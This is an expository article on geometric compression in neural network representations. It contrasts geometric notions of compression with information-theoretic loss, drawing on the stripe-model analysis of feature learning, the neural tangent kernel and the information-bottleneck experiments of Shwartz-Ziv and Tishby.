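# Geometric compression in neural network representations and its information-bottleneck explanation

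## Representations, mutual information and two kinds of compression

A neural network that classifies images or text turns each input into a series of vectors, one per layer, called representations. During training, these representations often draw closer together, cluster by class, or stop varying with features of the input that are irrelevant to the class. Researchers call such changes geometric compression. According to information-bottleneck theory, a good representation keeps what predicts the class and as little else about the input as possible. Proponents of the theory reported that networks lose information about their inputs during training, and they credited this loss with good generalisation, or performance on data outside the training set.

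However, vectors can move closer together without losing information. This raises the questions of when geometric compression is a loss of information and whether it matters for generalisation.

*Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* (2020, published in a physics journal in 2021), by Paccolat, Petrini, Mario Geiger and two colleagues, studies networks that learn to ignore irrelevant input directions. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020, revised in 2021), by Bernhard C. Geiger alone, reviews attempts to measure how much information a network's representations carry.

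### A small network and its representations

A feed-forward network is a chain of functions called layers. Kang, in *Deep feedforward networks*, writes a chain of three as f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), where the first function acts on the input x and each later one acts on the previous result. A typical layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation function, to every coordinate. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and the representation T is the vector of activations that a hidden layer computes for an input. Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps so that the network makes fewer errors on a set of labelled examples.

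The standard toy task is XOR. The input is a pair of binary digits, and the class is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, otherwise 0. No straight line through the plane separates the two classes, so a purely linear classifier fails. A network with one hidden layer of two units succeeds:

T = (max(0, x₁ + x₂), max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)), output = t₁ − 2t₂.

The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, one of the most common activation functions. The four possible inputs give these results:

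| Input X | Representation T | Output | Class Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The hidden layer gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same representation. Later layers therefore cannot distinguish these two inputs, but correct classification does not require it because both belong to the same class.

Measuring information requires treating the input as random. X is a randomly drawn input, Y is its correct class, and T is the representation the network computes from X. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, write the relation among these variables as a Markov chain, Y ↔ X ↔ T. The network computes T from X without access to Y, so T contains no information about Y that isn't already in X. The XOR network is also deterministic,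 so it always gives the same representation for the same input. In networks that add random noise to their activations, T varies even when X does not.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), the entropy H(X), in bits, is the sum of p(x) · log₂(1/p(x)) over all values. If the four XOR inputs are equally likely, H(X) is 2 bits. The representation T takes only three values, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. This is also the smallest average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify T. The best first question is whether T is (1, 0). Half the time the answer is yes, and otherwise one more question identifies T.

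Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable on learning another. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, defines it as

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T),

where H(X|T) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once T is known. In the XOR network, T = (0, 0) and T = (2, 1) each point to a single input and leave no uncertainty. T = (1, 0), which occurs half the time, leaves two equally likely inputs, or 1 bit. So H(X|T) is 0.5 bits and I(X;T) is 1.5 bits. This equals H(T), as it must for any deterministic network with finitely many inputs: once X is known, nothing about T remains uncertain.

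Tulsiani also works through a case in which neither variable determines the other. Two binary digits take the values 10, 01 and 11 with probability 1/3 each. Each digit alone has an entropy of about 0.918 bits and the pair has 1.585 bits, so their mutual information is 0.918 + 0.918 − 1.585, or about 0.25 bits. It is low because the second digit determines the first only when the second is 0, which means the first must be 1. When the second digit is 1, the first could still be either.

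Mutual information is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Calculating it does not involve the distances between values of T, so if the hidden layer had produced (0, 0), (5, 7) and (−300, 2) instead of its three actual vectors, with the same probabilities, I(X;T) would still be 1.5 bits.

### The data processing inequality

Processing cannot create information about the source. If a first layer computes T₁ from X, and a second computes T₂ from T₁ alone, then

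I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂).

This is the data processing inequality. Tulsiani proves the deterministic case, T₂ = g(T₁), in one step. Someone who knows T₁ can work out g(T₁), so knowing T₁ is as good as knowing both. Taking T₁ away and leaving only g(T₁) cannot lower the uncertainty about X.

Bernhard Geiger writes the full chain for a network with m hidden layers as Y – X – T₁ – … – Tₘ, and concludes from it that neither the information a layer carries about the input nor the information it carries about the label can increase with depth. In the XOR network, the information about the input is 2 bits at the input itself, 1.5 bits at the hidden layer and 1 bit at the output, while the information about the label is 1 bit throughout. The hidden layer therefore still carries half a bit about the input that the label does not require, which distinguishes (0, 0) from (1, 1). The output layer removes this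 half bit.

Losing information can also be harmful. Suppose the hidden layer had only its second unit, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). That unit returns 0 for three of the inputs and 1 for (1, 1), and its mutual information with the label is about 0.31 bits. No number of further layers, however wide or well trained, could restore it to 1 bit.

Information-theoretic compression is a fall in the true value of I(X;T). The data processing inequality guarantees that I(X;T) never rises from one layer to the next, but it does not constrain how I(X;T) changes at a given layer during training, because each training step changes the function that computes T. Whether I(X;T) falls during training is therefore an empirical question, and information-bottleneck theorists claimed that it does. They supported this claim with the information plane, which plots estimates of I(X;T) against estimates of I(T;Y) over training.

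### Four forms of geometric compression

Geometric compression has no agreed definition, and the term is used for at least four different changes in a representation. In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026), Adilova, Petzka and colleagues call this lack of a definition a central difficulty and observe that most researchers use a proxy, such as how tightly the classes cluster.

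The simplest form of geometric compression is shrinking, in which the whole cloud of representations becomes smaller. Two measures of the cloud's size are its diameter (the largest distance between any two representations) and its total variance (the average squared distance from the overall mean). Weight size directly controls the size of the cloud. For example, halving all the weights and biases of a ReLU layer halves every vector it produces.

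In clustering, representations of the same class move closer together relative to the distance between classes. Adilova and colleagues measure this by taking each pair of classes, adding their within-class variances and dividing the sum by the squared distance between the class means. Two classes with a variance of 1 each and means 10 apart have a ratio of 0.02. If the variances drop to 0.25 and the means do not move, the ratio drops to 0.005. Uniformly shrinking all the representations does not change the ratio, because it reduces the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. In the limiting case, called neural collapse, each class contracts to one point and the class means become equally spaced.

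Representations can also lose dimensions. A layer with 512 units produces vectors with 512 coordinates, but the vectors may all lie close to a surface that can be described by a few independent numbers. The effective dimension is roughly how many such numbers are needed. Paccolat and colleagues consider it a more robust measure of compression than estimates of information, and cite earlier evidence that deeper layers do compress by this measure. The set of vectors need not get smaller as its effective dimension falls, since a ball of points can flatten into a disc wider than the original ball.

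The fourth form of compression is insensitivity to some input directions. It is a property of the function that computes T, whereas the other three are properties of the resulting cloud of points. Paccolat and colleagues study data where the label depends on only some of the d input coordinates. They define the amplification factor as the ratio of the size of the first-layer weights along the informative directions to their size along the uninformative ones. When active, a unit that computes max(0, 100x₁ + x₂) responds a hundred times as strongly to a change in x₁ as to an equal change in x₂, as if the data had been squeezed a hundredfold along x₂ beforehand. In the networks they analyse, the ratio rises because the weights along the informative directions grow much faster than the rest. This compression is only relative, and the representations as a whole may well be spreading out while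 it happens.

Bernhard Geiger uses "geometric compression" to mean shrinking and clustering, whereas Mario Geiger and co-authors use it to mean insensitivity. A network could therefore show one and not the other without the two works contradicting each other.

### Why moving points together need not lose information

Dividing every representation in the XOR network by 1,000 changes the three vectors to (0, 0), (0.001, 0) and (0.002, 0.001). All distances shrink by a factor of 1,000 and the total variance by a factor of a million, which is drastic geometric compression by the first of the four standards. I(X;T) is still 1.5 bits, because the three vectors remain distinct and occur with the same probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The network classifies exactly as before if the output layer computes 1,000t₁ − 2,000t₂.

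Any reversible (one-to-one) transformation of T also leaves its mutual information with X unchanged, which Goldfeld and Polyanskiy list among the basic properties of mutual information. This follows from applying the data processing inequality twice. Computing T/1,000 from T cannot raise the information about X, and neither can computing T back from T/1,000, so the two amounts must be equal.

Tight clustering also need not reduce mutual information. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely images, half of cats and half of dogs, and a layer maps every cat to within 0.001 units of one point and every dog to within 0.001 units of another, with the two points one unit apart. A plot would show two dots. But if no two images have exactly the same vector, T still determines the image, and I(X;T) is the full 10 bits. It falls to 1 bit only if each class maps to exactly one point, which would look almost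 the same on the plot.

Reducing dimension can also preserve all the information. Points on the curve (x, x²) lie in a plane, and dropping the second coordinate puts them on a line. This loses no information, because squaring the first coordinate recovers the second. Similarly, a layer that outputs the pair (100x₁, x₂) is 100 times less sensitive to x₂ than to x₁ but still preserves x₂ in full, whereas a weight of exactly zero on x₂ would remove it.

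A layer can also lose information while increasing the total variance of the points. The four XOR inputs have a total variance of 0.5, and their representations in the original hidden layer have a total variance of about 0.69. The layer still loses half a bit of information because it maps two of the inputs to the same point.

I(X;T) in a deterministic network therefore depends on whether different inputs have exactly the same representation, not on how close their representations are. This holds only if the activations are read with unlimited precision. If the rescaled XOR activations were rounded to two decimal places, every input would give (0.00, 0.00) and the measured mutual information would be 0 bits, compared with 1.5 bits for the original activations rounded the same way.

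## How training suppresses input directions that do not affect the label

A layer becomes insensitive to an input direction when its weights along that direction stay small compared with its other weights. Paccolat and colleagues derived how ordinary training produces this imbalance, what limits it, and how much the imbalance lowers the error on new data. They worked with artificial data simple enough to analyse by hand, then looked for the same effects in a deep network trained on images.

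### The stripe model

Each input in the stripe model is a point with d coordinates, which are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is +1 or −1 and depends only on the first coordinate, x₁. In the version that Paccolat and colleagues simulated, the label is −1 when x₁ lies between −0.3 and about 1.19, and +1 otherwise. These limits make the two labels equally likely. The class boundaries are two parallel planes that divide the space into three regions. No single plane separates the classes, so a linear classifier fails, as it does on XOR. The other d − 1 coordinates vary just as much as x₁ but do not affect the label.

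The network has one hidden layer of h ReLU units (10,000 in the simulations):

f(x) = (1/h) · Σ vₙ · σ(wₙ·x/√d + bₙ),

where σ is the ReLU multiplied by √2, and unit n has a weight vector wₙ, a bias bₙ and an output weight vₙ. Each unit returns zero on one side of a flat boundary in input space and a positive number on the other, and wₙ is perpendicular to that boundary. All the weights and biases start as random normal numbers, so at first the weight vectors point equally in all directions.

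Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight by a small step to reduce the loss, a measure of error. Here it is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·F(x)), where y is the label and F(x) is the network's prediction. An example stops contributing to training once F(x) has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1.

### One number selects the regime

The prediction F is the change in the network's output since the start of training, multiplied by a scale α. That is, F(x) = α · (f(x) − f₀(x)), where f₀ is the output before training. F starts at zero everywhere and has to reach a size of about 1 on the training examples, so α determines how far the weights must move. If α is a million, f only has to change by about one millionth, and the weights barely move (the lazy regime). If α is one millionth, f has to change by about a million, which requires the weights to grow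 and reorganise (the feature regime).

In the lazy regime, the prediction changes in proportion to the tiny changes in the weights. Training then amounts to a kernel method, which predicts the label of a new input from a fixed measure of its similarity to each training example. Because the initial weight vectors have no preferred direction, this measure treats x₁ like every other coordinate, and training cannot correct it. In the feature regime, training changes the measure of similarity. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks by Learning Invariant Representations* (Petrini, 2023), a doctoral thesis from the same research group, compares the regimes to separate two possible causes of good performance. One is the architecture, which both regimes share, and the other is the adaptation of features, which happens only in the feature regime.

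Each unit has an amplification factor λ, the ratio of its informative to its uninformative weights. A global version, Λ, pools the squared weights of all units. The weight sizes are averages per direction, so Λ starts at 1 regardless of the number of uninformative directions. Paccolat and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples in ten dimensions while varying α from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁸. At large α, Λ stayed at 1 and the test error matched that of the fixed kernel. As α decreased, Λ rose, the test error fell, and each leveled off.

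### Compressing, fitting and over-fitting

In the feature regime, training has three stages: compressing, fitting and over-fitting. During the compressing stage, F is close to zero, so every example contributes fully to the gradient and each unit evolves independently of the others. Each unit's weight vector turns towards the x₁ axis while its informative weight grows exponentially, and its boundary settles at one of a few positions along that axis. A two-dimensional simulation with 10,000 examples had three such positions. The stage ends when the magnitude of F reaches about 1, after a time proportional to log(1/α).

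The fitting stage begins as examples stop contributing to the hinge loss, starting with those farthest from the planes that separate the classes. The remaining examples shift the units' boundaries along x₁ until the output follows the stripe. The global factor Λ peaks during this stage but keeps the same order of magnitude as before.

Eventually only a few examples still contribute, and the network fits their accidental features. Paccolat and colleagues have no theory of this over-fitting stage, but in their simulations it did not change Λ significantly.

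Most of the geometric compression thus takes place before the network fits the data.

### Why the imbalance stops near √p

With a finite number of training examples, p, the uninformative weights never become negligible. The reason is visible in the equations for a single unit during the compressing stage. Apart from constant factors, they are

dw₁/dt = v · average of (y · x₁) and dw⊥/dt = v · average of (y · x⊥),

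where w₁ is the unit's informative weight, w⊥ is its weight along any one of the uninformative directions, and x⊥ is the input coordinate along that direction. Each average runs over the p training examples, and examples for which the unit is inactive count as zero.

The label depends only on x₁. When a unit already points almost exactly along x₁, whether it is active on an example also depends only on x₁. The first average then combines correlated quantities, so it approaches a nonzero constant C as p grows. In the second average, x⊥ is unrelated to both the label and the unit's activity and is positive as often as negative, so its expected contribution is zero.

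But a training set is a finite sample. The average of p independent terms with mean 0 and a spread of about 1 typically misses zero by about 1/√p, which is 0.1 for 100 examples and 0.01 for 10,000. The equations become

dw₁/dt ≈ C · v and dw⊥/dt ≈ (N/√p) · v,

where N is a random number with a typical size of about 1. Both weights grow in proportion to the same exponentially increasing v, which cancels from their ratio:

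λ = |w₁| / |w⊥| → |C| · √p / |N|.

Longer training does not raise the ceiling on λ, because every step uses the same N examples. An accidental correlation between x⊥ and the label in those examples keeps pushing w⊥ in the same direction. Only more data weakens this correlation, and 100 times more data raises the ceiling tenfold.

The argument assumes that the unit already points along x₁. Before it does, w⊥ also grows or shrinks through an additional term proportional to its share of the unit's total weight. Paccolat and colleagues derived conditions under which w₁ outgrows this contribution, and checked numerically that their models meet them. Under these conditions, λ rises exponentially until sampling error limits it, and with unlimited data it would rise indefinitely. Reaching this limit takes a time proportional to log p, while the compressing stage lasts for a time proportional to log(1/α),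 so a larger training set requires a smaller α. Simulations in five and ten dimensions, with α set to one millionth, confirmed that Λ grows as √p.

### How much the compression lowers the error

The test error, or share of mistakes on new data, often falls as a power of the number of training examples: error ∝ p^(−β). A larger exponent β means faster learning. Three members of the group (Paccolat, Spigler and Wyart) had earlier calculated this exponent for fixed kernels with no preferred direction. Applied to the stripe model, their result gives

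β = d/(3d − 2) for lazy training.

The same calculation shows what happens if someone squeezes the data by a factor Λ along the uninformative directions before training. The error falls by a further factor of Λ^(−2(d − 1)/(3d − 2)). Substituting Λ = √p turns this into p^(−(d − 1)/(3d − 2)), and adding the two exponents gives

β = (2d − 1)/(3d − 2) for feature learning.

In ten dimensions, the exponent is 10/28 (about 0.36) in the lazy regime and 19/28 (about 0.68) in the feature regime. Training on 100 times as much data therefore multiplies the error by about 0.19 in the lazy regime and 0.04 in the feature regime. Halving the error takes about seven times as much data in the lazy regime and less than three times as much in the feature regime. The simulated learning curves agreed with both exponents.

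If the label depends on several directions and the boundary between the classes is simple and smooth, the lazy exponent stays the same and the feature exponent becomes (d + d⊥/2)/(3d − 2), where d⊥ is the number of uninformative directions. Paccolat and colleagues tested this formula on a cylinder in three dimensions, where the label depends only on whether the first two coordinates lie inside a circle. Λ again grew as √p, and the measured errors were consistent with the predicted exponents of 3/7 for lazy training and 1/2 for feature training. Because these exponents are close, the cylinder is a less demanding test than the stripes.

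| Task | Lazy exponent | Feature exponent | Error multiplier for 100 times more data (lazy) | Error multiplier for 100 times more data (feature) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe, d = 5 | 5/13 ≈ 0.38 | 9/13 ≈ 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Stripe, d = 10 | 10/28 ≈ 0.36 | 19/28 ≈ 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Cylinder, d = 3 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 | 1/2 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

### Compressing the data by hand

The feature exponent rests on the assumption that feature learning helps mainly through compression, rather than through some other change in the weights. To test this, Paccolat and colleagues measured Λ in a feature-regime network at the end of the compressing stage, divided the uninformative coordinates of the data by Λ, and trained a lazy network on the result. The lazy network cannot compress anything itself, yet its learning curve closely matched that of the feature-regime network on the original data. In the stripe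 model, relative insensitivity to the irrelevant coordinates accounts for nearly all of the advantage of feature learning.

The control is also relevant to the information-bottleneck explanation of generalisation. Dividing a coordinate by a finite number is reversible, so the squeezed data contain exactly as much information about the original inputs as before, yet the error fell. Squeezing changed the relative size of the coordinates, and therefore which inputs are similar under the kernel.

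### The neural tangent kernel

The similarity measure that governs gradient descent is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For two inputs x and z it is

Θ(x, z) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂W) · (∂f(z)/∂W),

where the sum runs over every weight and bias W in the network. Each derivative gives the change in the output when W changes slightly. Θ(x, z) is large when the weight changes that raise the output at z also raise it at x, so it determines how much a training step on one example alters the prediction for another. In the lazy regime the NTK keeps its initial form, and in the feature regime it evolves.

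For the stripe model, Paccolat and colleagues showed that as Λ becomes very large, the NTK approaches a sum of two terms. One depends only on the informative coordinates, and the other depends on the uninformative coordinates only through their dot product, x⊥·z⊥.

They computed the kernel's leading eigenvectors to see how this affects learning. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every training example, and a kernel method learns the patterns given by the leading ones most easily. Before training, the first ten contained almost no information about the label. After training, they contained much more, and the first alone captured most of the label's projection onto the ten.

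The group then froze the NTK at the end of training and used it in a kernel method on a new set of examples. This method performed about as well as the feature-regime network, and slightly better with the largest training set. By the end of training, the kernel contained most of what the network had gained from feature learning.

### A 16-layer network on handwritten digits

Paccolat and colleagues repeated these measurements on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with a network trained to tell odd digits from even ones. The network had 16 convolutional layers, in which each unit processes a small patch of the image and units at different positions share weights. The error fell with an exponent of about 0.5 in the feature regime and about 0.3 with the initial NTK, so 100 times more data reduces the error to about a tenth in the feature regime and about a quarter with the initial NTK.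 The leading eigenvectors again became more informative about the label, and the frozen final NTK again matched the trained network.

The group concluded that compression is also central to the network's performance on MNIST. The evidence is indirect because nobody specified in advance which directions of a digit image are irrelevant. Without that, λ could not be measured, and the argument relies on the resemblance between the two sets of results. A kernel could also come to align with the labels by becoming insensitive to something other than linear directions in pixel space.

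### Deformations and synonyms

The theory covers networks with one hidden layer, normally distributed inputs and irrelevant directions that are straight lines. Pixels in the corner of a photograph may be irrelevant in this sense. But *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (Petrini, Favero, Geiger and Wyart, 2021) points out that fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole preceding layer, tend to classify images better in the lazy regime. If irrelevant directions of this kind were the main structure in images, learning features should help these networks.

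Petrini attributes the failure to feature learning, which concentrates a network's units on a few directions. This concentration suits a stripe, where the label depends on only one direction. When small rotations or deformations leave the label unchanged, the network needs a function that varies smoothly along them, which requires units spread over a continuous range of directions. A fully connected network whose units cover only a few directions can overfit ones that do not affect the label. In the lazy regime, the units keep their initial spread, and deforming an image changes the network's predictions less.

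Petrini and colleagues measured sensitivity to deformation directly. They generated random smooth distortions τ that move pixels by about one pixel width, along with random noise η that changes the image by the same total amount. Their index is

R = typical ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² / typical ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²,

where "typical" means the median over test images and over distortions or noise samples. A value of 1 means that the network is as sensitive to smooth distortions as to noise. The comparison with noise matters because stability to distortions on its own did not correlate strongly with performance.

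Before training, R was close to 1 for every architecture. Training lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.1 in the leading image classifiers of the time but raised it in a fully connected network. The group compared 15 architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found a correlation of 0.97 between R and the test error. The error was roughly 0.2 · √R, so an R of 0.01 went with an error of about 2%. The architectures also differ in many other ways, so the correlation cannot establish that stability to deformation causes the low error.

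The stripe model suggests that R should fall as 1/p, where p is the number of training examples, because the response along an irrelevant direction is smaller by a factor of about 1/√p and R uses squared responses. On CIFAR-10, the networks needed about 1,000 examples before they became relatively stable. Beyond that point R kept falling, and over part of the range the decline was roughly compatible with 1/p.

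Deformations still do not explain the role of depth. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) observed that one hidden layer is enough to exploit a label that depends on a few linear directions, so that property cannot be why deep networks do better. They constructed an artificial task in which irrelevant variation occurs at every level of a hierarchy. Each class expands into a short sequence of high-level features, and each feature expands into a sequence of lower-level features, through L levels. Each class or feature can expand into any of m interchangeable sequences, which they call synonyms. Swapping one synonym for another never changes the class, but the label depends on every input coordinate, so no direction is irrelevant in the stripe model's sense.

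Deep networks learned the task from about n·mᴸ examples, where n is the number of classes, m the number of synonyms and L the number of levels. With eight classes, eight synonyms, three levels and sequences of length two, this is about 4,096 of the nearly 17 million possible inputs. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs, and deep networks in the lazy regime also needed exponentially more data as the input grew.

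Cagnetta and colleagues then swapped synonyms in the input and measured how far the second layer's representation moved, relative to the distance between the representations of two random inputs. This sensitivity and the test error dropped at the same training-set size. When the researchers rescaled the training-set size by n·mᴸ, the curves for different versions of the task overlapped. For hierarchical data, as for stripes, the benefit of learning features thus coincides with insensitivity to changes that do not affect the label, although the changes differ in form.

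### Information about irrelevant inputs

None of these experiments measured the mutual information between a representation and the input. Paccolat and colleagues avoided it because, they argued, it is "ill-defined" in a deterministic network and conclusions about it can depend on the architecture and the estimation method. They did estimate the information that individual NTK eigenvectors carry about the label. This is easier because each eigenvector supplies one number per example and the label has two values, whereas they warned that their estimator becomes biased in high dimensions. Petrini and colleagues separately objected that a fall in mutual information, even when correctly measured, does not show what the network has discarded.

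One way to meet that objection is to divide the input into parts known to be relevant or irrelevant and measure the information about each. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) did this in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, using a "teacher" network that generated the correct outputs and a "student" network that learned to reproduce them. The teacher used 30 of the 100 input coordinates and gave the other 70 a weight of zero. The student was a deep linear network, whose layers multiply by weights but apply no nonlinear activation function. Because the network was linear and the inputs were normally distributed, they could calculate mutual information exactly instead of estimating it from samples. To obtain a finite value, they did the calculation as if each hidden activation included random noise with a variance of 1, but they added no noise during training or testing.

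During training, information about the 30 relevant coordinates rose strongly, while information about the 70 irrelevant ones rose at first and then fell. The fall happened while the network was still fitting the relevant coordinates, not in the separate later phase that information-bottleneck theorists had proposed. Total information about the input showed no compression, so a plot of the total alone would not have shown the loss of irrelevant information.

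*How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?* (2019) describes a similar pattern in deep convolutional networks trained only to identify people from photographs. During training, the measured information about identity in the final layer's features increased, while the measured information about age, sex and yaw (the sideways angle of the head) decreased. Yaw is a better example of irrelevant information than sex, because the same person can face in any direction, whereas a representation that identifies a person perfectly also determines that person's sex. Information about sex therefore cannot vanish from such a representation, and a lower measured value may mean only that the information has become harder to extract.

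Two hidden units are enough to show how the total can rise while one part falls. Suppose that x₁ is relevant, x₂ is irrelevant, both are independent normal variables with variance 1, and the units compute

T₁ = a·x₁ + b·x₂ + noise and T₂ = a·x₁ − b·x₂ + noise,

with independent noise of variance 1 in each. The sum of the units depends only on x₁ and their difference only on x₂. The representation therefore carries ½·log₂(1 + 2a²) bits about x₁ and ½·log₂(1 + 2b²) bits about x₂, and the total is the sum of the two. If a and b both start at 1, each part is about 0.79 bits. If training raises a to 10 and lowers b to 0.5, the information about x₂ falls to 0.29 bits, but the total climbs from 1.58 to 4.12 bits.

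The outcome is different if b also grows, but more slowly than a. When a reaches 10 and b reaches 2, the amplification factor has risen from 1 to 5, which counts as geometric compression by Paccolat and colleagues' standard. But the information about x₂ has doubled, to 1.58 bits. The amplification factor depends on the size of the two sets of weights relative to each other, whereas this information measure depends on the size of each relative to a fixed amount of noise.

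## The information-bottleneck account of training

The information bottleneck began as a method for compressing a signal while keeping its relevant part, introduced in *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999). Rate-distortion theory, the standard theory of lossy compression, requires a distortion function, which assigns a penalty to every possible error. For speech, nobody knows the right function, because it depends on which features of the sound a listener's brain uses. Tishby and colleagues replaced the distortion function with a second variable, Y. The relevant part of a recording is then whatever predicts Y, which could be the transcript or the speaker's identity.

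### The bottleneck objective

The method looks for the representation T that minimises

I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y).

The number β sets the weight given to information about the label Y relative to information about the input. One more bit about the label is worth keeping if it requires keeping fewer than β more bits about the input. At β = 0, information about the label has no weight, and the best T is the same for every input. As β grows, finer details of the input become worth keeping if they help to predict Y.

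The four equally likely XOR inputs allow an exact comparison:

| Representation | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective, β = 0.5 | Objective, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same value for every input | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| The label alone | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | **−1** |
| The hidden layer | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| The input itself | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Here the best representation jumps from keeping nothing to keeping the whole label as β passes 1. If the label is partly random, the best representation can instead change gradually with β, tracing a curve in the information plane. The curve gives the largest I(T;Y) achievable for each I(X;T), and its slope at each point is 1/β.

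Tishby and colleagues also showed that an optimal representation satisfies

p(t|x) = p(t) / Z(x) · exp(−β · D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]).

The left side is the probability that input x receives representation t, and Z(x) makes these probabilities add up to 1. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. An input is therefore likely to receive a representation that implies label probabilities similar to its own, and a larger β strengthens this preference. The equation contains no distances between inputs, so two images that look nothing alike can share a representation.

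### Minimal sufficient statistics

Statisticians already had a concept for an ideal summary, the minimal sufficient statistic. A function T of the data X is a sufficient statistic for Y if it keeps all the information X contains about Y, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). It is minimal if it can also be computed from every other sufficient statistic.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.5 or 0.9. Let Y be that probability and X be the record of ten tosses. The number of heads is a minimal sufficient statistic for Y. It reduces the 1,024 possible records to 11 values, and the order of the tosses adds no information about Y. The number of heads together with the result of the first toss is also sufficient, but it isn't minimal. The same is true of the hidden layer in the XOR network, while the output is both sufficient and minimal.

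Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that the bottleneck relaxes this ideal in two ways: T may be random, and it may lose some information about Y. The relaxation is useful because, for distributions outside the exponential families, the dimension of a sufficient statistic grows with the sample size. However, according to *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019), minimising the bottleneck objective has no formal connection to finding minimal sufficient statistics when X is continuous.

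### From summaries to layers

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed treating each layer of a network as a summary of the input. Each layer can then be plotted in the information plane, with its information about the input on the horizontal axis and its information about the label on the vertical axis. Its distance from the optimal curve measures its inefficiency. By the data processing inequality, no layer can have more information about the input or the label than the layer before it. Ideally, each layer discards information about the input but little about the label.

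Tishby and Zaslavsky's 2015 paper contained a hypothetical path but no measurements. They saw "no reason to believe" that existing training algorithms would reach the optimum, and called for new algorithms that would bring the layers closer to it. In 2017, Tishby argued that ordinary training already moved them closer.

### The 2017 experiment

*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) uses a task with few enough inputs to enumerate. Each input is 12 binary digits, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns. The labelling rule ignores rotations of the sphere, and rotations divide the patterns into 64 groups. A pattern's group is enough to predict its label, so a representation needs at most 6 of the input's 12 bits. The labels are slightly random, and the mutual information between input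 and label, I(X;Y), is about 0.99 bits.

The network had hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 tanh units and two output units, although one figure caption gives slightly different widths. Training used stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. It used no explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. In the main experiment, each network trained on a random 85% of the patterns, or about 3,480.

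To estimate information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each neuron's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins. They ran all 4,096 patterns through the network and recorded which combination of bins each pattern produced. A layer of five neurons has 30⁵, or about 24 million, possible combinations. Î(X;T) is 12 bits if every pattern produces its own combination and 11 bits if the patterns share combinations in pairs. They repeated this for 50 networks with different initial weights and training samples, following them for up to 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set.

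Before training, the deeper layers carried little information about the label. Over the first few hundred epochs, Î(T;Y) rose quickly and Î(X;T) also increased, so the layers moved up and to the right in the information plane. For the remaining thousands of epochs, Î(X;T) fell while Î(T;Y) mostly continued to rise, so the paths bent to the left. The 50 networks followed such similar paths that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted their average.

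They interpreted Î(T;Y) as a measure of generalisation because they calculated it over all possible patterns. But in the main experiment, 85% of those patterns were in the training set, so the measure mostly reflects performance on the training data.

When the networks trained on only 5% of the patterns (about 205), the fitting phase looked much the same as with more data, but the layers lost label information during the compression phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described this as over-fitting and attributed it largely to compression. A fall in Î(X;T) can therefore accompany worse predictions.

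Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also compared fully trained networks across training sets ranging from 3% to 85% of the patterns. More data raised the final Î(T;Y), especially in the deeper layers. It also raised Î(X;T) in the middle layers, which they attributed to more details of the input becoming relevant when there are more examples to learn from. So across training-set sizes, better generalisation went with retaining more information about the input in those layers.

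### Four separate claims

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby drew four main conclusions about training:

- **Two phases:** networks first fit the labels and then spend most of training compressing the input.
- **Noise as the cause:** random fluctuations in stochastic gradient descent produce the compression.
- **Near-optimal layers:** trained layers end on or close to the bottleneck curve.
- **Better generalisation:** compression is largely responsible for the absence of over-fitting in deep learning.

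These claims can fail independently. For example, compression could occur for a reason other than noise, or without improving predictions on new data.

The evidence for two phases came from estimates on small artificial tasks. A second labelling rule, without rotational symmetry, gave similar paths. On the MNIST digits, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby examined only the gradients and inferred that compression would follow. They believed the phases were general but called for tests on larger problems.

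### Drift and diffusion

The proposed cause of compression depends on how gradients vary from batch to batch. For each layer, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby compared the average gradient with the size of its fluctuations. Early in training, in what they called the drift phase, the average was much larger, so the weights moved steadily towards lower error. After about 350 epochs, the training error was small and the fluctuations dominated, so the weights wandered almost at random. This diffusion phase began at about the same time as the leftward bend in the information plane.

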